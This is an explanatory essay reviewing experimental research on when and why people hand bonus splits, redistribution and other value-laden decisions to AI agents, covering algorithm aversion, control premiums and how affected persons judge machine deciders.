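# What drives people to hand social and distributive decisions over to AI agents

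## Decisions about other people, and the experiments that study them

AI agents are programs that act for a person as well as answering questions. They can now divide money, negotiate terms, choose who gets help and settle disputes. Psychologists and economists study whether and why people let them, mostly through small experiments with real payoffs.

A manager might have $1,000 to split between two colleagues. One brought in more revenue, but the other worked longer hours, earns less and has a sick parent to support. The manager can choose the split alone or let an AI agent choose it and pay out the money.

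A manager can compare an agent's forecast of next quarter's sales with the actual figure three months later, but no later event will show whether the agent split the bonus correctly. If the agent pays $700 and $300, one colleague might resign in anger, which would reveal something about the consequences of the split but not about what each of them deserved. Several respectable rules give different answers. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 empirical studies, lists equality, equity and need as bases for a fair distribution. Equality gives each colleague $500. Equity, meaning reward in proportion to contribution, gives $700 to someone who brought in 70% of the revenue. Need may favor the other colleague. Mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Computer scientists have written more than 20 formal definitions of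 fairness, and according to the review, many of them are incompatible with one another.

A *value-laden decision* trades off people's interests and has no answer that anyone can check. Bogert's *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* uses a similar division from a standard classification of group tasks, in which estimating a quantity and resolving conflicting interests are different types of task.

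The manager, who holds the decision and may hand it over, is the *principal*. *Delegation* means giving another person or a machine, the *delegate*, the authority to make the decision. If the manager asks the agent for a suggestion and then enters the amounts, that is *advice*, even if the manager follows the suggestion exactly. Most of the evidence on people working with AI does not involve delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments on human–AI teams, only a small subset of which involved any structured handover of decision authority.

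The two colleagues are *affected persons* because the decision sets their pay and they have no part in making it. A colleague who could turn the offer down or bargain over it would instead be a *counterpart*. Anyone else in the office who hears about the split and forms an opinion is an *onlooker*. The same person can hold any of these positions at different times, and may feel quite differently about the machine in each.

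Suppose, finally, that the manager's whole instruction is "split it fairly". The agent then has to choose equality, equity, need or some blend of them. Its *value specification* is the set of values and priorities it applies when its instructions leave the choice open, whether its developer wrote them down or the agent learned them in training. An instruction to pay half each would leave no such choice. The agent's choices under its value specification can differ a good deal from what people would have chosen. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports what happened when AI agents played six simple games that people had already played, in which one player chooses between two ways of splitting money with a passive recipient. The human players had divided fairly evenly between the two options, but AI agents with no added instructions strongly favored the right-hand option in nearly every game.

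### Aversion and appreciation began with forecasts

The two best-known findings about people and algorithms both come from tasks with a correct answer. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies of people choosing between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted past students' class ranks from eight facts about each student. They then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither.

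The model was more accurate than people. In the admissions task, its forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, because they had seen it make mistakes. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model outperform the human, but these groups were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen neither forecaster perform and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. The pattern held when the human alternative was another participant, though people then seemed more willing to choose the model. *Algorithm aversion* has since become the general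 name for reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even one that performs at least as well as the human alternative.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like the opposite. They measured advice-taking. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and revises, and the measure is how far the revision moves toward the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

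In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after receiving advice. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds (the truth was 164), but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Weight on advice measures how far participants moved toward the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it completely. It averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. People also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. This tendency to give more weight to an algorithm's judgment than to a person's is called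 *algorithm appreciation*. The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight.

The two papers conflict much less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier studies, participants who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. They then reused one of those tasks, ranking US states by airline passengers, without showing participants any track record. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% tied their bonus to the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. So part of what looked like distrust of machines was trust in oneself. Expertise also mattered. Seventy national security professionals heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people, which made their forecasts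 less accurate.

A third line of work varied the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) defines a task as objective if it involves quantifiable, measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and rests on opinion or intuition. Aversion to algorithms grows as a task seems more subjective. In a field test with advertisements, 2.1% of viewers clicked on an offer of dating advice from a human and 0.5% on the same offer from an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. Participants also rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with a long list of tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The human expert received the higher trust rating on 77% of the tasks, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), which reused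 the list.

How subjective a task looks depends partly on how it is described. Reliance on an algorithm's forecast of a stock index averaged 0.41 when Castelo and colleagues told people that stock prices follow numerical indicators, and 0.22 when they said that prices follow feelings and intuition. The gap almost closed, to 0.40 against 0.36, among participants who had first read that algorithms can compose music and recognize emotions.

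Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments. They found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which approaches zero in the most recent years.

A more important reason than age to be careful with these results is that they may not apply to splitting a bonus, even though that also looks very subjective. Many of the subjective tasks on the list are matters of taste, such as songs, jokes and gifts, where the person who gets the recommendation soon knows whether it was a good one. Hiring and firing employees comes closest to setting one person's interests against another's, as splitting a bonus does. The ratings also record what people said about trust, which is an unreliable guide to what they do when they face a real choice.

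The mechanism that Dietvorst and colleagues found is even harder to apply here because it requires a visible error. Someone can dislike or dispute the agent's split of $700 and $300, but can't point to a correct split that it missed. For the same reason, nobody can call it a mistake to keep the decision in human hands, as Dietvorst and colleagues could when people rejected a more accurate model. A later and broader account has a similar difficulty. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. For a bonus, "more capable" has no agreed meaning. Whether a task calls for a personal approach also depends on whom you ask. A recruiter may consider résumé screening impersonal, while the applicants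 consider it very personal.

The biggest gap in the forecasting experiments is that nobody else had anything at stake. Participants chose a forecaster to set their own pay, so they couldn't treat anyone unfairly, and they had no victim to face or blame to pass on. When someone else's money is involved, concerns about unfairness, victims and blame also affect the choice, and they may not all count against the machine. Experiments on redistribution have found that some people prefer the algorithm, and researchers have tested whether people delegate a donation choice in order to escape responsibility.

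### The games

To study such motives, experimenters use a handful of games with simple rules and real money. The amounts below are illustrative.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives $10, decides how much to give to a second player, and keeps the rest. The second player is affected by the decision but has no move. A dictator who cares only about money gives nothing, so any giving reflects fairness or concern for how one looks. When the dictator delegates to a machine, the machine picks the amount and the dictator still keeps the rest. Researchers also use the game to study onlookers. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), raters judge how socially appropriate each possible split is, from nothing for the recipient up to £10. Some judge a human dictator, and others judge a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to which a human has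 delegated the decision.

In the *ultimatum game*, the second player, or responder, can veto the split. The proposer offers part of the $10, and the players are paid accordingly if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Refusing an offer of $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so the responder pays to punish the proposer. Because the responder is a counterpart who can refuse, a proposer who delegates has to consider how the responder will take an offer from a machine.

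In the *trust game*, a sender has $10 and may send any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender sends $s$ and gets back $r$, the sender ends with $10 - s + r$ and the receiver with $3s - r$. If the sender sends everything and gets back half of the tripled sum, each ends with $15. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender ends with $0 and the receiver with $30. A sender who expects this keeps the $10, and the pair forgoes a possible gain of $20. A sender might let a machine decide how far to trust, and a receiver might let one decide how much to repay.

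The *prisoner's dilemma* has both players move at once, without knowing the other's choice:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 each | you $0, other $5 |
| You defect | you $5, other $0 | $1 each |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does ($5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, $1 instead of $0 if the other defects), but if both defect, each gets $1 when they could have had $3 by cooperating.

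The *collective-risk dilemma* extends the same tension to a group and adds a chance of losing everything. In a common version, six players start with $40 each, and in each of ten rounds they put $0, $2 or $4 into a shared pot. If the pot reaches $120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability $p$ that everyone loses what they have left. If all six pay an equal share of $20, each keeps $20 for certain. If nobody pays, each can expect $40(1-p)$ on average, or $4 when $p$ is 0.9 and $36 when $p$ is 0.1. Sharing the payment equally therefore beats paying nothing only when $p$ is above one half, and even then each player would prefer that the others pay. Delegation here can mean programming an agent before the first round. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes this as a form of commitment, since it stops players from changing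 course during the game.

*Redistribution by a third party* comes closest to the manager's problem. Two workers have earned $8 and $2, and a third person may move money between them. The experimenter pays the third person a fixed fee, so the choice reflects views about fairness rather than self-interest. If the $8 worker produced four times as much, an equity rule leaves the earnings unchanged and an equality rule moves $3. If both did the same work and a coin toss set their pay, both rules give each worker $5. Experimenters can let the third person hand the task to an algorithm, or let the two workers choose who will judge them. These designs address different questions, and the answers may differ.

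An estimate of how much an agent's value specification matters has to begin with how often people delegate such decisions. Their choice may depend on whether affected persons and onlookers accept a machine, whether principals want to shed responsibility, what they can ask for under a given form of instruction, and how they weigh control against results when an agent bargains. The remaining steps, in order, are to correct for other people's reactions, project a delegation rate, and work out what the agent's own values add.

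## Measuring how often people delegate

The *delegation rate* is either the share of decisions that people hand over when they can, or the share of people who hand over at least one. The two can differ. Suppose 100 managers each have ten bonuses to split. If 30 managers leave all ten to an AI agent and the rest leave none, both rates are 30%. If every manager leaves three to the agent, the rate is still 30% of decisions but 100% of managers.

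A researcher also has to decide whose choice to record, what alternatives to the AI to offer, whether the choice has real consequences, whether people can take the decision back, and whether to ask for a yes-or-no answer or a price. Any of these can change the measured rate of delegation even if people's views on delegating stay the same.

### Who chooses, and instead of what

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should decide in ten scenarios, most of them involving some serious risk. In every country, a strong majority chose the human. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral decision. They delegated it significantly more often when they could delegate to an AI than when they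 could delegate to another person.

Both results can be right. Nobody in the survey had the decision to make, so respondents answered as onlookers or as people it might one day affect. Their answers help predict whether the public will tolerate a machine's decision, but they are a poor guide to how often principals will delegate one.

*Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* recorded the choices of workers and managers in the same setting. Workers chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. In a second set of experiments, managers chose whether to delegate their hiring decisions to the algorithm. In the baseline versions, workers mostly chose the manager, and managers mostly kept the decision. Averaging the two groups would hide that workers were comparing the algorithm with a stranger, while managers were comparing it with themselves. It would also hide that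 different information mattered to each group. More workers chose the algorithm when they knew that it ignored gender, while managers chose it more often after feedback on their own performance.

The alternative on offer matters as much as the person's position. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 delegate a decision when they can keep it or give it to an AI agent, and 20 delegate when they can keep it or give it to another person. A researcher who offered only the AI as a delegate would find that 70% refuse it, and would probably report strong algorithm aversion. But since 80% refuse to delegate to a person, most of the reluctance is about giving up the decision at all, and the AI is the more popular delegate.

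The same 100 people can produce other results. Suppose 15 would delegate to either the AI or the human, 15 only to the AI, 5 only to the human and 65 to neither. Of the first 15, 10 prefer the AI. If the 65 had to delegate, 20 would pick the AI and 45 the human.

| Options on offer | Keep the decision | Give it to the AI | Give it to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or AI | 70 | 30 | – |
| Keep or human | 80 | – | 20 |
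| Keep, AI or human | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| AI or human only | – | 45 | 55 |

In the last row, a majority prefers the human, and most of that majority would rather not delegate to anyone. Kaiser and colleagues gave their respondents the same kind of choice, so the majority they found may overstate how much people with a decision to make object to AI.

Even the first two rows don't show how many people would refuse both delegates if each row comes from a separate sample. When 30% of one sample accept the AI and 20% of another accept the human, the share who would refuse both could be anything from 50% to 70%. Asking the same people about both delegates reveals that share, but the first answer may influence the second. To check for this, a researcher can randomize the order and see whether the gap between the AI and the human remains when only first answers are counted.

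In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked each participant how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting, which also differed in the kind and number of decisions. Participants delegated too little to both agents, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may stem less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions.

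This fits the invented example closely, and it's the best evidence here that an experiment offering only an AI delegate can mislead. The finding of underuse doesn't apply to splitting a bonus, which has no correct answer to measure the delegates against. The ranking of the two delegates doesn't depend on having a correct answer, though it could still reflect beliefs about which performs better. The ranking may also depend on who the human is, since someone who prefers an AI to a randomly chosen stranger might still prefer a trusted colleague to the AI.

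### Stakes, vetoes and prices

A hypothetical question lets people state a principle without facing any consequences. No one loses money, and delegating saves no effort and avoids no blame, so some of the likeliest reasons to delegate are missing. If the delegation rate stays the same whether the scenario involves $10 or $10,000, the answers may not reflect what people would do in practice. Researchers can test this directly by presenting the same choice, such as a donation, both for real and hypothetically.

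Experimenters who use real money often pay for only some of the choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), each of 296 participants had four sets of 13 choices between lotteries, and AI agents made the choices in three of those sets on the participant's behalf. The experimenters paid out one set at random, so any choice could count. This costs less but also lowers the stakes, since a delegation choice that determines one set in four has only a 25% chance of affecting anyone's pay.

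People delegate much more often when they can take the decision back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants ran competing firms. Some could hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each series of rounds, while others received the algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Delegation rates ranged from 45% to 86% and were significantly higher among those who could override.

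When people can override an algorithm, using it is closer to taking advice than to delegating, because they still decide in every round whether to accept its price. The override rate therefore helps measure how much authority they have handed over. Suppose 80% of people sign up for an algorithm they can overrule, and then overrule it 40% of the time. The algorithm sets 48% of the prices, slightly less than if half of all the people had permanently handed over pricing. A study that reports only the 80% greatly overstates people's willingness to give up control.

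Many people seem to want something between full delegation and none. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey covering tasks at work and in everyday life, compares trust in AI agents with trust in human workers and in teams of both. In their own words, participants often favored letting AI do large parts of a task while a person stayed involved, oversaw it or had the final say. The people in *Choose Your Agent* who preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate in negotiations also valued staying in control. Most of these people would count as refusing AI if asked a yes/no question about full delegation, but as accepting it if asked about delegation with a veto.

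A yes/no question also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Someone who would let the agent split the bonus for an extra $1 and someone who wouldn't do it for $500 both answer no. *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2024) instead used a menu that varied the payment for giving up control to an algorithm. The row where a person switches on such a menu gives the lowest payment they would accept, which can be negative for someone who would pay to be rid of the decision.

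A menu of payments shows how the delegation rate changes with the amount offered. In an invented example, 30% of participants delegate for nothing, 55% for $5 and 80% for $20. A firm that made delegating slightly more convenient would see the rate jump. If the rate instead stayed at 30% up to $20, the same change would do almost nothing. Some participants switch back and forth between rows, usually because they haven't understood the menu, and a careful study reports how many do this. In the 2024 experiment, information about the algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it when ceding control cost more than trusting their own assessment, but they still used it too little.

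Another way to measure how much people value control is a conjoint-choice experiment, in which people choose between packages that differ in several respects at once. Researchers infer from these choices which features people would give up to get others. Gabi Schaap of Radboud University used this method and found that people trade control against benefits and weigh the two differently depending on the context.

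### The control premium

The price a person sets for delegating can combine several reasons. A manager who wants $20 before letting an agent decide may expect a worse decision, dislike the uncertainty, or want to be the one who decides. Economists call the part due to the last reason the *control premium*, which is the amount a person would give up to keep a decision, apart from any effect on the outcome.

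*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) found that people often keep authority even when delegating it would benefit them materially. This suggests that people place a premium on authority itself, but it doesn't measure that premium, because a person might keep authority out of pessimism about what the other person would do with it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) used an experiment designed to rule out this and other explanations.

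In their game a principal and an agent, both human, have a project that either of them could run. Whoever runs it picks one of two versions and an effort level, which is the percentage chance of success, and pays the cost of the effort. In one of the ten games a success pays the principal 220 points under the version the principal prefers and 190 under the one the agent prefers. A failure pays 100. An effort of 60 costs 36 points, so a principal who keeps control and chooses 60 can expect

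$$100 + 0.6 \times (220 - 100) - 36 = 136.$$

A principal who delegates pays nothing for effort. If the agent picks the other version and an effort of 40, the principal can expect

$$100 + 0.4 \times (190 - 100) = 136.$$

A principal who cares only about expected earnings should delegate to any agent whose effort is at least 40. Bartling and colleagues asked each principal for the lowest effort at which they would delegate, before the principal knew what the agent had chosen. At that effort, keeping the decision and delegating it are equally attractive to the principal. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, this threshold doesn't depend on the principal's guess about the agent's effort.

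Suppose the principal will delegate only if the agent's effort is at least 60. At exactly 60, delegating is worth $100 + 0.6 \times 90 = 154$ points and keeping control is worth 136, yet the principal is indifferent between them. The principal therefore values control itself at 18 points, about 13% of 136.

Expected earnings aren't quite the right measure, because people differ in how they feel about risk and about the other player's payoff. So in a second part of the experiment, principals met the two gambles from each of their ten games again, as 20 plain lotteries in random order. Nobody told them where the lotteries came from. For each one they stated its *certainty equivalent* (CE), the sure payment they considered just as good. The computer then drew a sure payment at random. Participants received it if it was at least as high as the amount they had stated, and otherwise played the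 lottery, so they had no reason to misstate. The premium is the difference:

$$\text{control premium} = \text{CE of delegation lottery} - \text{CE of control lottery}$$

Among 69 principals, the delegation lotteries were worth 16.7% more on average than the control lotteries. The premium was positive for 83% of principals and negative for 16%, and its average was positive in all ten games. The gap was only 7.1% when measured by expected earnings, as in the example above, so the size of the premium depends a good deal on how one values the lotteries. The premium roughly doubled when Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of small sums. But two stake levels in a student laboratory don't establish whether the result holds for sums as large as a company's annual bonus pool.

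The method can't measure preferences beyond the ends of its scale. Principals who demand the lowest possible effort might have paid extra to delegate, and those who demand the highest might have refused on any terms. Principals chose one end or the other in about 18% of cases, which makes the average premium less reliable than it looks.

Using a newer method, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found in *Choosing (not) to choose* that a majority value having the choice, while a substantial minority are averse to it. An average premium of zero could therefore describe a population in which nobody cares about control, or one split between people who would pay to keep a decision and people who would pay to give it up. The second population would delegate far more often.

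The agents in Bartling and colleagues' experiment were people, and the premium on keeping control might differ when the agent is an AI. That depends largely on why people value control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested three motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance mattered significantly, in both countries. If people mainly want to do the task themselves, they should be about as reluctant to hand it to a machine as to a person. The premium would then lower both delegation rates by similar amounts, and the greater willingness to use the AI that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found would need another explanation. If the motive had been independence from others, people might have accepted a machine more readily than a person.

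### Doubt or dislike

People also keep decisions because they think they're good at making them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* finds that people in an online fact-checking experiment responded weakly to AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own judgment than because they lacked confidence in the AI. Overconfidence, even without a low opinion of the AI, could also explain why the managers chose the hiring algorithm more often after feedback on their own performance.

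Where people do treat a machine worse than a human, they may doubt its ability or they may dislike it whatever its ability. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, adapts a model of gender discrimination to tell these apart. A person judges a piece of work using two things, the work itself and a prior belief about whoever produced it. The clearer the evidence in the work, the less the prior belief counts. In slightly simplified notation, aversion is

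$$w\,(\mu_H - \mu_A) + (c_A - c_H).$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_A$ are the abilities that people expect of humans and algorithms, and $c_H$ and $c_A$ are how much they dislike work by each, regardless of quality. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the evidence gets clearer. Suppose people expect humans to be better by 10 points and dislike work by algorithms 2 points more than work by humans. Aversion is then 10 points with unclear evidence ($w = 0.8$), 4 with clear evidence ($w = 0.2$), and 2 with perfect evidence ($w = 0$). The part that shrinks as evidence improves comes from doubt about algorithms' ability, and the part that remains comes from dislike.

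Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, earning £0.50 for every correct judgment. Everyone saw the same answers, but some participants were told that economists had written them, some were told that AI chatbots had, and the rest were told nothing about the source. Half the participants got objective questions, such as what happens to the price of apples after a 24% tax. The others got questions that Antoniou classed as subjective, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis.

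Labeling answers as coming from economists or chatbots made no significant difference. The number of answers a person accepted minus the number they rejected was 0.26 higher for economists on the subjective questions and 0.12 higher for chatbots on the objective ones. Because the experiment found no significant aversion to chatbots, it couldn't show whether doubt or dislike causes such aversion.

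This null result is weak evidence. Antoniou puts the chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect at about 52%, and the margin of error on the subjective questions runs from about 0.4 in the chatbots' favor to 0.9 in the economists'. The two sets of questions also may not have worked as intended. The model requires the subjective questions to be harder to judge, but people judged about 1.2 more answers correctly on those than on the objective ones. The subjective questions also had official answers, which at least 70% of academic economists had agreed on. Participants were marking work and had no decision of their own to give up, so the study could not detect a control premium. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people delegate and could later regret it.

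This approach has a deeper problem when the decision is how to split a bonus. There is no correct split to compare against, so the experimenter can't make the evidence of quality clearer. In the model, $w$ therefore stays near 1, and the experimenter can't distinguish doubt from dislike, however many people take part.

An experimenter could still separate them by fixing the outcome. If managers know that the AI and a human colleague would both pay each person $500, and still demand more money to let the AI do it than to let the colleague do it, they can't be worried about the split. If the outcome isn't fixed, the experimenter could pay managers for correctly guessing what each delegate will do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* did something similar by asking people to guess how many of their choices each AI agent would predict correctly. When the decision is about bonuses, managers would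 guess the amounts each delegate will pay, which anyone can check even when nobody can say whether they're fair.

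## Checking whether those affected and onlookers accept a machine

A manager who would like an AI agent to split a bonus between two colleagues may still do it personally if the colleagues would resent a machine's decision, or if the rest of the office would think less of a manager who used one. Predicting delegation therefore also requires evidence on how the people affected and onlookers view it. They don't share the manager's reasons for delegating, because using a machine doesn't save them work or spare them blame.

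### Objections in principle

The best-known evidence comes from onlookers who judged decisions about life and death. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), ran nine studies with Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, participants read a short scenario with either a human or a machine in charge, and rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that decider to make the decision. The machine scored lower in all of these cases:

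| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery scenarios, a child hit by a car will probably be paralyzed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing the child. The doctor and the computer each decide to operate. Even participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated the computer 0.72 points lower than the doctor, so their objection can't come only from expecting machines to choose badly.

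Bigman and Gray argue that people find machines less acceptable than humans as decision-makers because they see machines as lacking a full mind. They measured perceptions of *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, and *experience*, the capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear or compassion. In the parole study, participants rated a supercomputer at 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. They estimated that perceived agency accounted for about half of the gap in acceptability for parole, and perceived experience for a tenth. For the missile strike, experience accounted for about two-thirds and agency for much less.

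Such an analysis can't establish that perceptions of mind cause the objection, because people who dislike machines making decisions may also rate their minds lower. A more direct test tried to change the perception by having some participants hear the medical computer speak in an emotional voice and describe itself as able to feel. Their ratings of its experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that a feeling machine may have unsettled people enough to cancel the benefit. It's also possible that a lack of feeling is not the main reason people object.

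Evidence of ability had a large effect, but only when participants compared the doctor and the computer directly. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% did. Other participants read about only one decider, and they found the computer no more acceptable at 95% than at 75%. An affected person usually meets only one decider, so better performance may increase acceptance less in practice than the 72% suggests. Some decisions, such as how to split bonuses, also have no success rate to report.

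Participants were much more comfortable with a machine as an adviser than as the decision-maker. Out of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide. But in eight experiments on end-of-life care, with 5,837 participants in all, people approved less of withdrawing life support when the doctor was an AI rather than a human, even if the AI only recommended it. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support or carried out euthanasia at the patient's request.

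All these scenarios were hypothetical, and the human was often a doctor, an officer or a committee of experts. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) studied people who could delegate a task that affected a third party. Participants hesitated to delegate it to a machine, and impartial observers were fairly critical of those who did. According to Hüholt and Szech, the observers rewarded people less for choosing a machine than for choosing a human. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor trust in it explained the pattern, nor did the other factors Gogoll and Uhl tested in a follow-up survey. They conclude that people may simply be averse to machines in moral matters.

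They reached that conclusion by ruling out other explanations, so one they didn't test could still be correct. Whatever causes the observers' reaction, it is useful for forecasting whether people will delegate. The participants in Hüholt and Szech's own experiments delegated more readily to an AI than to a person, but someone with the same preference may hold back at work if colleagues are watching.

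### Letting an algorithm divide your earnings

Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, gave the choice to affected persons and used real money. Their 362 participants, mostly students in Hamburg, took part online. Those who were not deciders first earned tokens in three ways:

- **Luck:** a virtual coin toss paid 100 green tokens for heads.
- **Effort:** participants had 15 seconds to count the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones. They did this twice, for 100 yellow tokens each time.
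- **Talent:** finding the missing piece of a pattern, in a puzzle from an intelligence test, paid 100 blue tokens.

Until the end, participants knew only that each color would be worth between 1 and 6 cents a token. This kept them from caring about only the most valuable color. The experimenters then put participants in pairs, showed them both sets of earnings and asked each of them whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. The human was another participant, who received a flat fee and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm was based on a survey of several hundred people who had considered the same tasks. If the pair disagreed, the choice was made at random. Participants did this six times with different partners, and one of the six rounds counted for pay.

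The three kinds of income matter because fairness principles differ on which of them a person deserves to keep. A *libertarian* rule lets people keep all their earnings, and an *egalitarian* rule divides everything equally. A *meritocratic* rule redistributes income from luck but lets people keep what they earned through effort and talent. A *choice egalitarian* rule lets them keep only what they earned through effort, since people choose neither their luck nor their talent.

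Suppose Anna counts both grids correctly and solves the puzzle but loses the coin toss, while Ben wins the toss and earns nothing else. In most sessions, a green token was worth 5 cents and the others 4 cents, so Anna would have earned €12 and Ben €5.

| Rule | Luck (€5) | Effort (€8) | Talent (€4) | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | keep | keep | keep | €12.00 | €5.00 |
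| Egalitarian | share | share | share | €8.50 | €8.50 |
| Meritocratic | share | keep | keep | €14.50 | €2.50 |
| Choice egalitarian | share | keep | share | €12.50 | €4.50 |
| None of these | keep | share | share | €6.00 | €11.00 |

The egalitarian rule moves €3.50 from Anna to Ben. The meritocratic rule moves €2.50 the other way, from the poorer player to the richer one, because all of Ben's income came from a coin toss. In the last row, Anna loses half of what she worked for and Ben keeps all his winnings, which none of the four principles would justify.

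Participants chose the algorithm in about 64% of 1,152 choices. These choices weren't independent, because 192 people made six each. But even if each person's six choices counted as one, the margin of error would run from roughly 57% to 70%, still a majority.

### Bias didn't explain the majority

People may have wanted to avoid a biased human. To test this, Chugunova and Luhan had everyone say at the start whether they preferred a painting by Paul Klee or one by Wassily Kandinsky. Even a trivial division like this can lead people to favor their own group. In some sessions, participants knew which painting their partner and the human decider preferred, and knew that the decider would see their own preference too. If fear of bias drove the choice between human and algorithm, people should have chosen the algorithm when the decider shared their partner's taste, and the human when the decider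 shared their own.

Participants chose the algorithm at similar rates whether the decider's taste in paintings might count against them (64.6%) or help them (63.4%). The rate was 63.3% in sessions that kept the paintings private.

A shared taste in paintings is a weak substitute for the loyalties and prejudices of a real office, but participants did react to it. When the paintings were visible, they rated the eventual splits about 0.3 points lower for both satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales, even though the deciders didn't favor their own group. There was also weak evidence that people who thought humans could easily be unbiased chose the human more often. Stronger group divisions can also affect how people judge machines. Starke and colleagues describe a US experiment on policing by Miller and Keiser, in which Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human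 ones, but only when their group lacked representation among the human deciders. Fear of bias can therefore make people favor a machine, but it doesn't explain why most participants in Chugunova and Luhan's study chose one.

People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, but being ahead through luck made no difference. Chugunova and Luhan suggest that those who had earned more through effort or talent expected a human to recognize this. If so, they were probably mistaken, because the human deciders divided tokens equally more often than the algorithm did.

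### Liking the decider more than the decision

After seeing the results, participants were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm than with a human decider. Across all sessions, satisfaction was 0.17 points higher for a human after adjusting for differences in the splits, though this was only marginally significant. When people who had been given a choice of decider rated both kinds, they rated the human 0.25 points higher on satisfaction and 0.24 points higher on fairness. Being able to choose the decider didn't raise the ratings, and neither did getting the one they had asked for.

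Splits that fitted no principle, like the one in the last row of the table, upset participants most. They lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points and perceived fairness by 1.38, more than losing tokens did (0.52 and 0.72). But participants largely accepted a principle they didn't hold themselves. One who thought an equal split was fair added that giving the better player more would have been understandable too. This suggests that when an AI agent divides money, the people affected care more that it follows some recognizable principle than that it follows their own.

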